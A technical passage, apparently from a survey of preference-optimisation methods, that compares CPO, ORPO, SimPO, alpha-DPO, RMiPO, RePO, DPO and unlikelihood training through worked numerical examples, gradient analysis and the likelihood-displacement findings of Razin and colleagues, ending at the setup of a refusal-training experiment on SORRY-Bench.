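| SFT on y+ | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| DPO with SFT loss on y+ | 84.74 | 82.42 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 82.43 |

The last two rows differ only in the reference model, and leaving it out did no harm. When two systems differ by one point on this scale, people agree with the rater about which is better roughly 75% of the time, so the advantage in translating from English is probably real. There is no advantage in translating into English. The same raters had chosen the training pairs, but this affects both rows. Four bilingual judges also rated Chinese-to-English sentences, giving CPO's output an average of 5.16 out of 6 and the original model's 4.86.

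The rejected translations had to be good. When Xu and colleagues replaced them with copies of y+ whose words had been randomly deleted and swapped, the score for translation from English dropped from 85.74 to 83.13.

The CPO paper puts DPO's memory use at twice that of CPO. However, its experiments trained only about 12 million added parameters and left the other 13 billion frozen, so a second copy of those 12 million would have been enough to reconstruct the reference model.

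### ORPO: SFT and preference training in one stage

ORPO trains a pre-trained model directly on preference pairs, so there is no SFT model to use as a reference. The pre-trained model would be a poor substitute, because SFT is meant to move the model away from it.

Let p be the exponential of a response's average log-likelihood per token, which is one divided by its perplexity. For pair A, p₊ is 0.33 and p₋ is 0.14. For pair B they are 0.22 and 0.37. The loss is

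−log p₊ − λ log σ(log[p₊/(1 − p₊)] − log[p₋/(1 − p₋)])

The first term is the SFT loss. The second compares the odds of the two responses, with a weight λ.

#### How the log-odds relate to unlikelihood

Hong and colleagues cite unlikelihood training as a motivation. Writing each log-odds as log p − log(1 − p) shows how close the two methods are. The difference in log-odds equals

(log p₊ − log p₋) + [−log(1 − p₊)] − [−log(1 − p₋)]

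| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| log p₊ − log p₋ | 0.900 | −0.500 |
| −log(1 − p₊) | 0.405 | 0.252 |
| −log(1 − p₋) | 0.145 | 0.459 |
| Difference in log-odds | 1.159 | −0.706 |
| Preference loss, before weighting by λ | 0.273 | 1.107 |

Like unlikelihood training, ORPO lowers −log(1 − p₋), which has the form of an unlikelihood term for the rejected response. But ORPO also lowers log p₋, which has no lower limit.

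For a single-token response, the two parts push on the token's score with strengths p and 1 − p, which sum to 1 at every probability. ORPO's push therefore doesn't fade as the bad token becomes less likely. It weakens only through the logistic factor, which compares y− with y+ and equals 0.24 for pair A and 0.67 for pair B.

In longer responses, p is an average over all the tokens, whereas unlikelihood training penalises each token according to its own probability. The gradient of the log-odds with respect to log p is 1/(1 − p), the sum of 1 from log p and p/(1 − p) from the unlikelihood part. For the rejected response in pair A, these terms are 1 and 0.16. The unlikelihood part is larger only when p is above 0.5, meaning a perplexity below 2. The factor 1/(1 − p) rises with p, from 1.01 at p = 0.01 to 10 at p = 0.9, although Hong and colleagues write that it amplifies gradients when the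 likelihood is low.

#### Why odds instead of probabilities

Hong and colleagues chose a ratio of odds over a ratio of probabilities because a model that is still learning the task should not suppress rejected responses too hard. The loss falls to 0.13 when the input to the logistic function is 2. If p₊ is 0.5, reaching that input requires lowering p₋ to 0.07 with a ratio of probabilities, but only to 0.12 with a ratio of odds. The advantage disappears for improbable text, where odds and probabilities are nearly equal.

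The ORPO paper supports its choice of the odds ratio over the probability ratio by drawing pairs of probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and comparing the spread of the two log ratios. The spread of the log-odds ratio is about 1.8 times as large. Multiplying the log-probability ratio by 1.8 would produce the same spread, so the comparison is partly about scale.

The SFT term replaces the reference model, and λ is small, at 0.1 for Mistral-7B, 0.2 for Llama-2-7B and 0.25 for the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2. At λ = 0.1, the loss is close to ordinary SFT with a mild penalty. In pair A, it raises log p₊ with force 1.04 and lowers log p₋ with force 0.03. In pair B, the forces are 1.09 and 0.11.

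The penalty still had a clear effect at λ = 1. In OPT-350M, SFT on the preferred answers had raised the likelihoods of the preferred and rejected answers together. ORPO raised the likelihoods of the preferred answers about as much but lowered those of the rejected ones.

ORPO may also make a model's answers to the same prompt less varied. Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 160 prompts and measured how similar the five were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The average was 0.89 for Phi-2 trained with ORPO and 0.80 with SFT and DPO. For Llama-2, the averages were 0.90 and 0.89. However, answers to different prompts were less alike with ORPO.

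### SimPO: average likelihood and a target margin

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log-likelihood per token as the reward, as RRHF does, but with a logistic loss. With a₊ and a₋ for the averages of the two responses, the loss is

−log σ(β(a₊ − a₋) − γ)

where γ is the target margin. Take β = 2 and γ = 1. Pair A has an average gap of +0.9, so the logistic function receives 0.8 and the loss is 0.371. Pair B has an average gap of −0.5, so the function receives −2 and the loss is 2.127. As in RRHF, dividing by length reverses both rankings, so pair B needs training more than pair A.

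#### The argument from generation

Meng and colleagues drop the reference model to save memory and to make the training reward match the likelihood that guides generation. DPO rewards a change relative to the reference, which can leave y+ with a lower average log-likelihood per token than y−. If DPO raises the log-likelihood of y+ in pair B from −18 to −16, its implicit reward favours y+, but y+ still averages −1.33 per token, against −1.0 for y−. After DPO training, y+ had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs.

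The argument fits beam search, which often ranks candidates by their average log-likelihood. It fits sampling less well, because sampling draws one token at a time and doesn't compare the averages of whole responses. Meng and colleagues sampled their models' answers for AlpacaEval 2, so the match between training and generation is only approximate, and SimPO's results may not depend on it.

#### Length bias

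Length is a stronger reason to average log-likelihoods over tokens. As with SLiC-HF, a loss on the raw gap pushes hardest on pairs with a longer y+, and training then offsets the extra tokens by making long text unusually predictable.

Meng and colleagues tested this by removing the division by length from SimPO. They then measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-likelihood on held-out data. A positive value means longer responses tend to be more predictable under the model.

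| Training | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| SimPO without division by length | 0.82 |
| DPO | 0.59 |
| SimPO | 0.34 |

SimPO's value is close to that of the SFT model before preference training. DPO falls in between because the reference model's log-likelihood also drops with length, so subtracting it removes part of the effect. Without division by length, pairs with a shorter y+ ended training with negative average gaps, like pair B's. The model trained this way wrote long, repetitive answers, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

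Averaging also creates an imbalance, because it divides each response's gradient by that response's length. Each token in pair A's ten-token rejected response therefore gets twice the weight in the gradient of a token in the twenty-token preferred one. As a result, the SimPO loss is not a function of the raw gap, and its gradient is not a multiple of ∇log π(y+|x) − ∇log π(y−|x).

#### What the target margin does

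The push on a pair is at half its maximum when the gap in average log-probability per token equals γ/β. This ratio ranges from 0.12 to 0.8 nats per token in the published settings. At 0.5, as in the example above, the rejected response has 1.65 times the perplexity of the preferred one. For two answers of 200 tokens, the gap in total log-probability is then 100 nats, much larger than the margins of 1 to 20 nats in the hinge losses.

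Meng and colleagues add γ to the Bradley-Terry model as a home advantage for the rejected response. With γ = 1, a judge would choose y+ only 27% of the time if the rewards were equal. γ makes more sense as a requirement for a wider gap between the rewards. It is hard to defend as a description of judges, since y+ is simply whichever response they chose.

As SimPO's target margin γ increased, the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly kept rising, but the win rate rose and then fell. The preferred responses also became less likely.

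#### What keeps SimPO near its starting model

The SimPO loss does not refer to the starting model, but Meng and colleagues still found a fairly small KL divergence from it. They credit a small learning rate, training data from many domains, and the tendency of large language models to learn new material without forgetting the old. Their learning rates were between 20 and 67 times smaller than in their SFT stage, and they made a single pass over the data. With other settings, the model could drift further, because the loss does not penalize divergence from the starting model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO under aggressive training.

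The measurement used preferred responses from held-out pairs, so it could miss drift in text that only the trained model would write. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with proper tuning, but they acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

A larger β reduced the divergence in both methods, and more sharply in DPO. SimPO has no reference model, but a larger β lowers its target margin γ/β and makes the gradient fade sooner once a pair has passed that target. With Mistral-7B, smaller values of β gave more divergence but also better win rates, perhaps because the SFT model was weak.

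### Margins that differ between pairs

SimPO uses the same margin for every pair, whereas DPO's margin varies from pair to pair with the reference gap. Two later methods are meant to restore this variation.

#### α-DPO

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaDPO*, add a term to SimPO's margin:

−log σ(β(a₊ − a₋) − γ − αM*)

M is β(gap − gap_ref), the difference between the pair's implicit rewards. M* is M standardized over the dataset to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Gradients do not flow through M*, so it only affects the weight on each pair.

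With α = 0, this is SimPO. Wu and colleagues present α = 1 as the DPO end of the scale, but the formula doesn't lead there. Without the standardisation and the division by length, the input to the logistic function is

β gap − γ − αβ(gap − gap_ref)

At α = 1 the trained model's gap cancels, leaving β gap_ref − γ. Each pair's weight therefore stays fixed during training, whereas DPO's weight shrinks as that gap widens. The reference gap also has the opposite sign to the one in DPO.

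α-DPO is easier to understand as SimPO with more weight on pairs that are improving quickly. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, a pair whose M is two standard deviations above the mean has a margin of 1.2, and one equally far below has a margin of 0.8. At pair A's average gap, with β = 2, the weights from the logistic function would be 0.35 and 0.27, compared with 0.31 in SimPO. *Pre-DPO* also favours pairs that a model has been able to learn.

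Wu and colleagues object that DPO's reference model cannot distinguish good responses from bad, since its gap fluctuates with no clear pattern during training. DPO doesn't need the reference to do this, because it takes the preference from the label and subtracts the reference gap only as a baseline. They also argue that SimPO in effect uses a uniform reference with γ as its gap, but a uniform reference over responses has a gap of zero. A constant positive gap would require a reference that favoured y+ by the same amount in every pair, which is impossible without the labels.

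α-DPO needs the reference model's likelihoods, so it belongs with DPO in terms of cost.

#### Mutual information in place of a reference

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, identify something else that a reference model provides. By Bayes' rule,

log π(y|x) = log π(x|y) + log π(y) − log π(x)

The term log π(y) measures how common the response is regardless of the prompt, so it is high for stock phrases such as "That's a great question". Dividing by a reference model's likelihood largely cancels this term while the trained model is still similar to the reference. Methods without a reference model keep the term, and dividing the log-likelihood by the response's length does not remove it.

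RMiPO keeps SimPO's reward but calculates each pair's margin from log π(y|x) − log π(y), the difference between the log-likelihoods with and without the prompt. If this difference is no higher for y+ than for y−, the margin takes its maximum value. Otherwise, it decays exponentially towards a minimum as y+'s advantage grows. With whole-response likelihoods, a 3-nat advantage moves the margin 95% of the way to its minimum, so the margin is usually close to one of its two extremes. The reward itself can still favour stock phrases, because RMiPO corrects only the margin.

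Liao and colleagues conclude from experiments and an analysis of the gradient that γ matters more than β, which they treat as only a scale factor. But β also appears inside the logistic function, and SimPO's target is γ/β, so changing either parameter changes the target.

### RePO: back to a hinge

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, replace SimPO's logistic function with a ReLU, the function max(0, z). The loss is

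max(0, γ − (a₊ − a₋))

This is RRHF's hinge loss with a positive margin and no SFT term. β no longer appears, and γ is now in nats per token. With γ = 0.5, the loss is 0 for pair A and 1 for pair B.

RePO is the limit of SimPO as β goes to infinity, if the target γ/β stays fixed and the loss is divided by β. The table shows the logistic weight on each pair for a target of 0.5.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
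|---|---|---|
| SimPO, β = 2 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| SimPO, β = 10 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| RePO | 0 | 1 |

In experiments with Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, SimPO's win rate rose as β increased from 1 to 10, then levelled off near RePO's. The logistic function's smoothness therefore seems to contribute little here, which matches what Tang and colleagues found for losses with a reference model.

The hinge also skips pairs that have passed the margin. At γ = 0.4, these made up 48% of pairs by step 200 and 58% by step 400, near the end of training. Raising γ kept more pairs in training and widened the average gap, but the win rate first rose and then fell. Lowering γ from 1.0 to 0.2 during training worked better than keeping it fixed, perhaps because stronger updates help early on.

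Wu and colleagues suggest monitoring the average gap instead of KL divergence because it takes less compute. A curve that earlier research had fitted to reward and KL divergence also described the relation between average gap and win rate. But drift that makes both responses less likely by the same amount changes neither the average gap nor the raw gap.

Wu and colleagues' theoretical case for the ReLU is weaker than their experiments. The 0-1 loss counts a wrong ranking as 1 and a right one as 0. On a bounded range, the ReLU is proportional to the tightest convex function that lies below this loss, and they infer that RePO has the same best solutions as the 0-1 loss. This holds for a single pair, but when pairs conflict, minimizing the total ReLU loss may not minimize the number of wrong rankings.

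A variant called RePO++ keeps the logistic weight for pairs below the margin and gives zero weight to the rest. It restores the extra emphasis on badly ranked pairs and can also be added to DPO.

### Reference models, drift and memory

Raheja and Pochhi list the target margin as SimPO's form of regularisation, alongside DPO's implicit KL penalty. But a larger β in DPO holds the gap closer to the reference gap, while a larger γ in SimPO makes training widen the gap for longer. Even RePO, which stops widening the gap completely at its margin, limits only the difference between two likelihoods.

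Estimates of the memory saved also vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the saving at 70 to 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, or one to two bytes per parameter. Meng and colleagues found that, with an 8-billion-parameter model, SimPO used about 10% less memory per processor and 20% less running time than an ordinary DPO implementation. The small memory saving is plausible because training all of a model's parameters commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, including gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A frozen reference model adds only two bytes per parameter, and DPO doesn't need to keep that model in memory during training if the reference likelihoods are already stored.

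The table counts full models in memory during training, leaving out any separate model that ranks or labels the responses.

| Method | Reference model | What limits drift | Models in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood training | None | Likelihood loss on good text; the penalty fades as bad tokens become rare | One |
| Pairwise Cringe loss | None | Likelihood loss on y+; the gate closes as the gap widens | One |
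| SLiC-HF | None | SFT loss on a target text; the hinge stops at the margin | One |
| RRHF | None | SFT loss on the best response; the hinge stops at zero | One |
| DPO | Usually the SFT model | The push fades as the gap moves away from the reference gap | Two, or one with stored likelihoods |
| IPO | Usually the SFT model | The push reverses beyond a target set from the reference gap | Two, or one with stored likelihoods |
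| CPO | Uniform over responses | SFT loss on y+ | One |
| ORPO | None, and no separate SFT stage | SFT loss on y+, with a small λ | One |
| SimPO | None | Small learning rate and one pass over varied data | One |
| α-DPO | The SFT model, for the margin only | The same training settings as SimPO; the reference affects only the weights on pairs | Two, or one with stored likelihoods |
| RMiPO | None | The same training settings as SimPO | One, with extra passes that omit the prompt |
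| RePO | None | The same training settings as SimPO; the hinge stops at the margin | One |

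## How the three kinds of loss move token probabilities

Unlikelihood training, DPO and the hinge loss all lower the likelihood of bad text. They differ in how strongly they act on each response, when they stop, and which other tokens gain or lose probability.

### The gradients side by side

A training step adds ∇log π(y+|x), times some weight, to the model's parameters and subtracts ∇log π(y−|x), times another weight. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng et al., 2024) describes most preference losses by these two weights. In the table, the unlikelihood penalty applies to every token of y−, and SLiC-HF uses y+ as the target of its SFT term.

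| Loss | Weight on y+ | Weight on y− | When the push on y− stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | 1 | αp/(1 − p) for a token of probability p | Never, but it fades as each token becomes rare |
| DPO | βσ(−β(gap − gap_ref)) | The same | Never, but it fades as the gap widens |
| Hinge alone | 1 below the margin, 0 above it | The same | When the gap reaches the margin |
| SLiC-HF | 1 + λ below the margin, λ above it | 1 below the margin, 0 above it | When the gap reaches the margin |

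For any one preference pair, the gradients of DPO and the hinge loss alone have the same direction and differ only in size. The gradient of unlikelihood training has a different direction because it weights each bad token by that token's odds.

DPO's weight starts at 0.05 when β is 0.1, a twentieth of the hinge's. Wu and colleagues point out that optimisers such as Adam cancel most of this constant factor, because they rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients. The variation in weight between pairs and over the course of training remains.

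The weights apply to log-likelihoods rather than raw probabilities. *3D-Properties* (2024) shows that DPO's derivative with respect to the raw probability π(y−|x) becomes very large as y− becomes improbable. When the log-likelihood of y− is 10 nats below that of y+, this derivative is 22,000 times the derivative with respect to π(y+|x). But a tiny probability changes very little even when the token scores behind it change a lot, and the paper finds that the gradients on those scores have the same scale in both responses.

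### Where the two responses first differ

Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, work out what the losses do to individual tokens. They compare unlikelihood training and DPO with ExMATE (exponential maximum average treatment effect), a loss that Tuan, Albalak and colleagues (2022), in *CausalDialogue*, had introduced to make a chatbot's reply depend more on the preceding utterance. The ExMATE loss is

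−(average log-likelihood per token of y+) + β p̄₋

where p̄₋ is one divided by the perplexity of y−, a quantity that ORPO also uses. The first term is the SFT loss. The penalty can't exceed β, and its gradient shrinks as y− becomes less likely.

At the first position where the two responses differ, the preceding text is the same, so both tokens come from the same probability distribution. Raising the y+ token's probability lowers each other token's score in proportion to that token's probability, and lowering the y− token's probability raises the other tokens' scores by the same amounts. These changes cancel in DPO and the hinge. The table shows the score changes for the four-token vocabulary used earlier for unlikelihood training, with all weights set to 1.

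| Token | Probability | DPO or hinge | Unlikelihood | ExMATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.20 | +1 | +1.10 | +0.92 |
| Rejected | 0.60 | −1 | −1.20 | −0.84 |
| Other | 0.15 | 0 | +0.075 | −0.06 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0 | +0.025 | −0.02 |

Tuan and Wang conclude that DPO only exchanges probability between the preferred and rejected tokens. This holds exactly for the scores but only roughly for the probabilities, because softmax makes all the probabilities sum to one. After the DPO step in the table, the other two tokens' combined share rises from 20% to 20.7%. If the preferred token had started at 0.60 and the rejected one at 0.20, the same step would have lowered that share to 10.5%.

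Unlikelihood training changes every token's score, but it raises the other tokens' scores only when the rejected token's probability is above 1/(1 + α), where α is the penalty's weight. Tuan and Wang call this weight β, so they write the threshold as 1/(1 + β). For ExMATE the threshold is 1/β, so the other tokens' scores never rise if β is 1 or less. Much of the difference between these two losses and DPO comes from their SFT term, which takes probability from every token except the preferred one. SLiC-HF also has an SFT term.

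Unlikelihood training's gradient on the preferred token stays bounded as the rejected token's probability p₋ approaches 1, although Tuan and Wang write that it explodes. The extra push in their formula is βp₋p₊/(1 − p₋), where p₊ is the preferred token's probability, and it never exceeds βp₋ because p₊ can't exceed 1 − p₋. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) derives the same threshold and argues that training above it lowers the correct token's probability because this makes the gradient smaller. But gradient descent reduces the loss, not the size of the gradient, and the preferred token's score still rises in the table, where the rejected token is above the threshold.

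### Rejected tokens after the responses diverge

Tuan and Wang assume that the model predicts nearly the same distribution for both responses at every position. For HH-RLHF, they take the difference to be zero because the two responses share a prompt. This is correct only up to the first differing token. After that, the model predicts the tokens of y+ and y− from different preceding text, and DPO and the hinge simply minimise the log-probability of the rejected token at each position in y−.

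The probability taken from that token goes mostly to tokens that were already likely, because lowering one token's probability raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities (*Anchored Policy Optimization*, 2026). The next table shows a single large step on a rejected token that the model rarely writes. The unlikelihood column leaves out the SFT term.

| Token | Before | Minimising log p | Minimising −log(1 − p) |
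|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Most likely | 80.0% | 89.0% | 80.1% |
| Other | 15.0% | 8.7% | 14.9% |
| Other | 4.0% | 2.1% | 4.0% |

Minimising log p, where p is the rejected token's probability, lowers p by less than one percentage point but raises the most likely token's probability by nine points, nearly all of which come from the other two tokens. The unlikelihood penalty changes almost nothing because its gradient is proportional to p, which is small here.

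This concentration of probability is called the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reproduced it with a bare softmax and no neural network, so the effect doesn't depend on language or on the model's architecture. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) predicts that DPO makes a model's distribution more peaked overall as more tokens are affected. A hinge loss has the same effect at each step until the gap reaches the margin.

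### Tokens that both responses share

Preferred and rejected responses often share words, as in one of Tuan and Wang's examples, "I'm doing great today" and "I'm doing great yesterday". They show that the DPO gradient for shared tokens is zero only if the two whole responses are equally likely. If y+ is more likely, the gradient lowers the probabilities of the shared tokens.

This can't be right for a shared beginning. The terms for "I'm doing great" are identical in both log-likelihoods, so they cancel:

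gap = log p(today | I'm doing great) − log p(yesterday | I'm doing great)

The same cancellation happens in any loss of the form ℓ(gap), including the hinge without its SFT term. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives the cancellation in DPO's gradient token by token.

Tuan and Wang's error comes from mixing token probabilities with whole-response probabilities. They treat the gradients of the two responses' probabilities as equal and then divide each by its response's probability. But the gradient that reaches a shared token is proportional to the probability of the whole response, so the division gives the same result for both responses, and the difference between the results is zero.

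A zero gradient doesn't guarantee that the shared beginning keeps its probability, because updates for later tokens change the same parameters and can shift it. Fodeh and colleagues point out that the zero gradient also leaves DPO with no direct signal for learning a correct token in the shared beginning when the model is unsure of it. The SFT term in SLiC-HF provides that signal.

The cancellation also requires equal weights on the two responses. SimPO divides by length, so its weights differ when the lengths do. It would lower the probability of a shared beginning in pair A, where y− is shorter, and raise it in pair B, where y+ is shorter.

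Unlikelihood training acts directly on the beginning that the responses share and can lower the probability of its words, as with "of" in the earlier example. Tuan and Wang blame this effect for the broken language that the method can produce. The net push on a shared token's score, (1 − p) − αp, never falls below −α, although they describe the decline as explosive. With ExMATE, the net push is (1 − βp̄₋)(1 − p) for responses of equal length. This is never negative when β is 1 or less, so ExMATE avoids this damage to grammar.

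#### Shared tokens after the first difference

In another of Tuan and Wang's pairs, one response begins with "We" and the other with "They", and both end in "hiking". The text before "hiking" differs, so DPO's two gradients for that token need not cancel. If an update changes the scores in both contexts together, the score of "hiking" changes in proportion to its probability in y− minus its probability in y+. For example, the score falls if the probability is 0.4 in y− and 0.6 in y+. This direction agrees with Tuan and Wang's formula if the formula's probabilities refer to this one token instead of the whole responses.

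Yuan, Zeng and colleagues analyse a pair of responses that differ in one token. They assume that the shared tokens after it are more likely in y+ than in y−. In their idealised model, one DPO step leaves the probabilities of the tokens before the difference unchanged, raises the probability of the preferred token, and lowers the probabilities of the shared tokens after it.

They tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the likelihood of the correct answer rose. When both answers ended in "sentiment", the likelihood fell, and it fell further when they ended in "sentiment based on my judgement".

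The problem is larger for structured output. Fodeh and colleagues trained models to extract information from text as JSON records, in which brackets and field names surround a few meaningful labels. Only 13% to 20% of the tokens determined whether a record was correct. After the first token where the preferred and rejected responses differ, the gradients from identical brackets no longer cancel, so part of DPO's gradient acts on the brackets. *GAW-PO* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by comparing the gradient of each rejected token with that of the preferred response, and penalising the token less when the gradients are similar.

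### Experiments with DPO, unlikelihood training and ExMATE

Tuan and Wang tested the losses on two datasets. They measured perplexity on the preferred responses, and "agility", which they define as π(y+|x) − π(y−|x), a difference in probabilities instead of log-probabilities.

CausalDialogue contrasts contexts, not answers. The same reply appears after the conversation it belongs to and after a slightly different one, and the model should find it more likely in the right place. With T5 models of up to 738 million parameters, the results were:

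- DPO learned almost nothing, with high perplexity and an agility of about zero.
- Unlikelihood training improved agility but had higher perplexity than SFT.
- ExMATE improved both measures.

The model predicted nearly the same tokens in both contexts, so the two gradients almost cancelled. This explains DPO's failure better than the reason Tuan and Wang give, which is that the two probabilities differed by less than 10⁻²⁶. Long responses all have tiny probabilities, and those in pair A differ by less than two billionths even though one response is seven times as likely as the other. Models trained with the other losses could still learn the reply from the SFT term, which DPO lacks. DPO's derivation also assumes a single prompt, since Z(x) doesn't cancel between two different prompts. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how DPO performs on ordinary preference pairs.

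HH-RLHF does contain ordinary pairs. With Pythia-2.8B, DPO improved agility the most but also worsened perplexity the most. ExMATE had the lowest perplexity and the second-highest agility, though its lead over SFT and unlikelihood training was small. Running SFT before DPO helped, but with Pythia-6.9B this combination still improved agility while worsening perplexity. Using ExMATE instead of SFT as the first stage improved both measures.

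The agility results call for caution. By definition, agility can't exceed the probability of y+, so a loss that makes preferred responses much less likely should keep agility low. A few short, high-probability responses may dominate the average.

Raising β had opposite effects in the two losses. In ExMATE, β multiplies the penalty, so raising it increased agility and lowered the probability of preferred responses. In DPO, a larger β makes the gradient shrink sooner, which reduced agility and preserved those probabilities.

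GPT-4 then compared responses from the Pythia-2.8B models, with the remaining comparisons undecided:

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|
| ExMATE against DPO | 47% | 40% |
| ExMATE against SFT, then DPO | 32% | 36% |
| ExMATE, then DPO, against SFT, then DPO | 56% | 38% |

Human raters agreed closely with GPT-4. The last comparison is the most informative because both models were trained in two stages and differed only in the first. It supports using rejected responses before DPO begins, but not replacing DPO with ExMATE. All these models are small by current standards.

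Yuan, Zeng and colleagues tested a hinge loss, which Tuan and Wang did not, when they trained Mistral 7B on the Reddit summaries. DPO lowered the likelihood of both responses, while SLiC-HF, which combines a hinge loss with an SFT term, raised the likelihood of the preferred one. The SFT term is a more likely reason than the hinge, because CPO, which combines an SFT term with DPO's logistic loss, also raised it.

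## Why the preferred response can become less likely

As shown earlier, a loss on the likelihood gap can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. The table shows three ways training can widen the gap for pair A, which starts with log-likelihoods of −22 for y+ and −20 for y−.

| Outcome | y+ | y− | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| y+ rises, y− falls | −15 | −25 | +10 |
| Both fall | −30 | −40 | +10 |
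| Both rise | −8 | −18 | +10 |

At β = 0.1, the DPO loss drops from 0.693 to 0.263 in all three cases. The second row shows likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues define this for a whole dataset, as when the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses falls while training reduces the loss.

They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as y+, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The size of the fall in y+'s probability doesn't determine which kind it is. Pair A's preferred response started with a probability of about 0.3 billionths, so its fall frees almost no probability for other responses. The danger is that the same update changes the likelihood of many other responses, including some that mean the opposite of y+.

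### Training on a single pair of words

Earlier work had attributed displacement to large datasets, long responses or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues designed an experiment without any of these factors. Each prompt asked whether the model would make a given statement, and the answer was one word. After one pass of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, they ran DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, with one preferred and one rejected word. The table shows averages over up to ten runs with different prompts.

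| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Gainers with the same meaning | Gainers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variant of "No" | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
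| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The variants are separate tokens for the same word, with a leading space or different capitalization. The probability of Llama's "Yes" therefore fell from 0.99 to 0.03 without changing the answer's meaning. Such drops were harmful when the preferred and rejected words were similar. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to output "Yes".

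These figures are the largest falls between any two training steps, so a word may have recovered some of its probability later. The reversal of meaning was less common without the SFT stage. The preferred word still lost probability in all six cases, but words of opposite meaning gained notable probability only when Gemma-2B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never".

### How "Yes" can gain from a comparison of "No" and "Never"

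Before the softmax, a language model turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector W of its own, the token unembedding, and the token's score is the inner product of W and h. A DPO step on a pair of single tokens changes both kinds of vector:

- It adds a multiple of h to the vector of the preferred token and subtracts the same amount from that of the rejected token.
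- It moves h in the direction W₊ − W₋, the difference between the two tokens' vectors.

The first change does not affect any other token's score, like the exchange between two tokens in the earlier table of score changes. The second changes every token's score in proportion to the inner product of that token's vector with W₊ − W₋.

In an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, the first coordinate measures denial and the second measures plainness. "Never" is a stronger denial than "No". The hidden embedding starts at (0.2, 1), and the step size is 0.05.

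| Token | Vector | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (4, 2) | 2.80 | 2.86 | 81% | 70% |
| Never (rejected) | (6, −2) | −0.80 | −1.86 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Yes | (−4, 2) | 1.20 | 2.00 | 16% | 30% |

The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (−2, 4), which points toward less denial and more plainness. "Yes" aligns with that direction better than "No" does, so it gains the most. The log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" still widens from 3.6 to 4.7 nats, as the loss requires. If h were frozen, the same step would raise the probability of "No" to 82%.

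The difference vector in this example is exactly perpendicular to the vector of "No". In real models, Razin and colleagues found that the part of W₊ − W₋ perpendicular to W₊ was larger than the part along it for every pair of words in the table. Much of what the model learns from such a comparison therefore has little to do with the preferred word.

### The CHES score

In longer responses, the hidden embeddings at all positions come into play. Lowering a token of y− also affects the model's predictions at positions in y+ where the hidden embedding points in a similar direction. Razin and colleagues add up these influences, each multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. On average, over 69% of the coefficients were positive, so they simplified the sum by setting all of them to 1. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

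CHES(y+, y−) = ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖²

H₊ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of y+, and H₋ is the same sum for y−. The score's first term, the inner product of H₊ and H₋, estimates how much training against y− lowers the likelihood of y+. The second term, the squared length of H₊, estimates how much training in favour of y+ raises it. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the likelihood of y+. Computing the score takes one pass through the data and no training.

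To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank response pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions with answers rated by a language model. They took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group separately. The likelihood of the preferred responses fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Two other measures of similarity, the number of edits separating the two responses and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict the falls.

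The score also depends on response length. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B, so a longer rejected response usually means a higher score. If every hidden embedding were the same vector of length one, pair A would score 20 × 10 − 20² = −200 and pair B would score 12 × 24 − 12² = +144. High-scoring pairs in UltraFeedback often had the longer rejected response. Razin and colleagues did not compare the score with the difference in length alone, so length might account for some of the score's success. To filter data, they used a version of the score that divides each sum by its number of tokens.

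### Training a model to refuse and getting fewer refusals

The next experiment used full responses instead of single words. Razin and colleagues trained on about 370 of the 450 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generated two answers to every request. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred over non-refusals. If both answers had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

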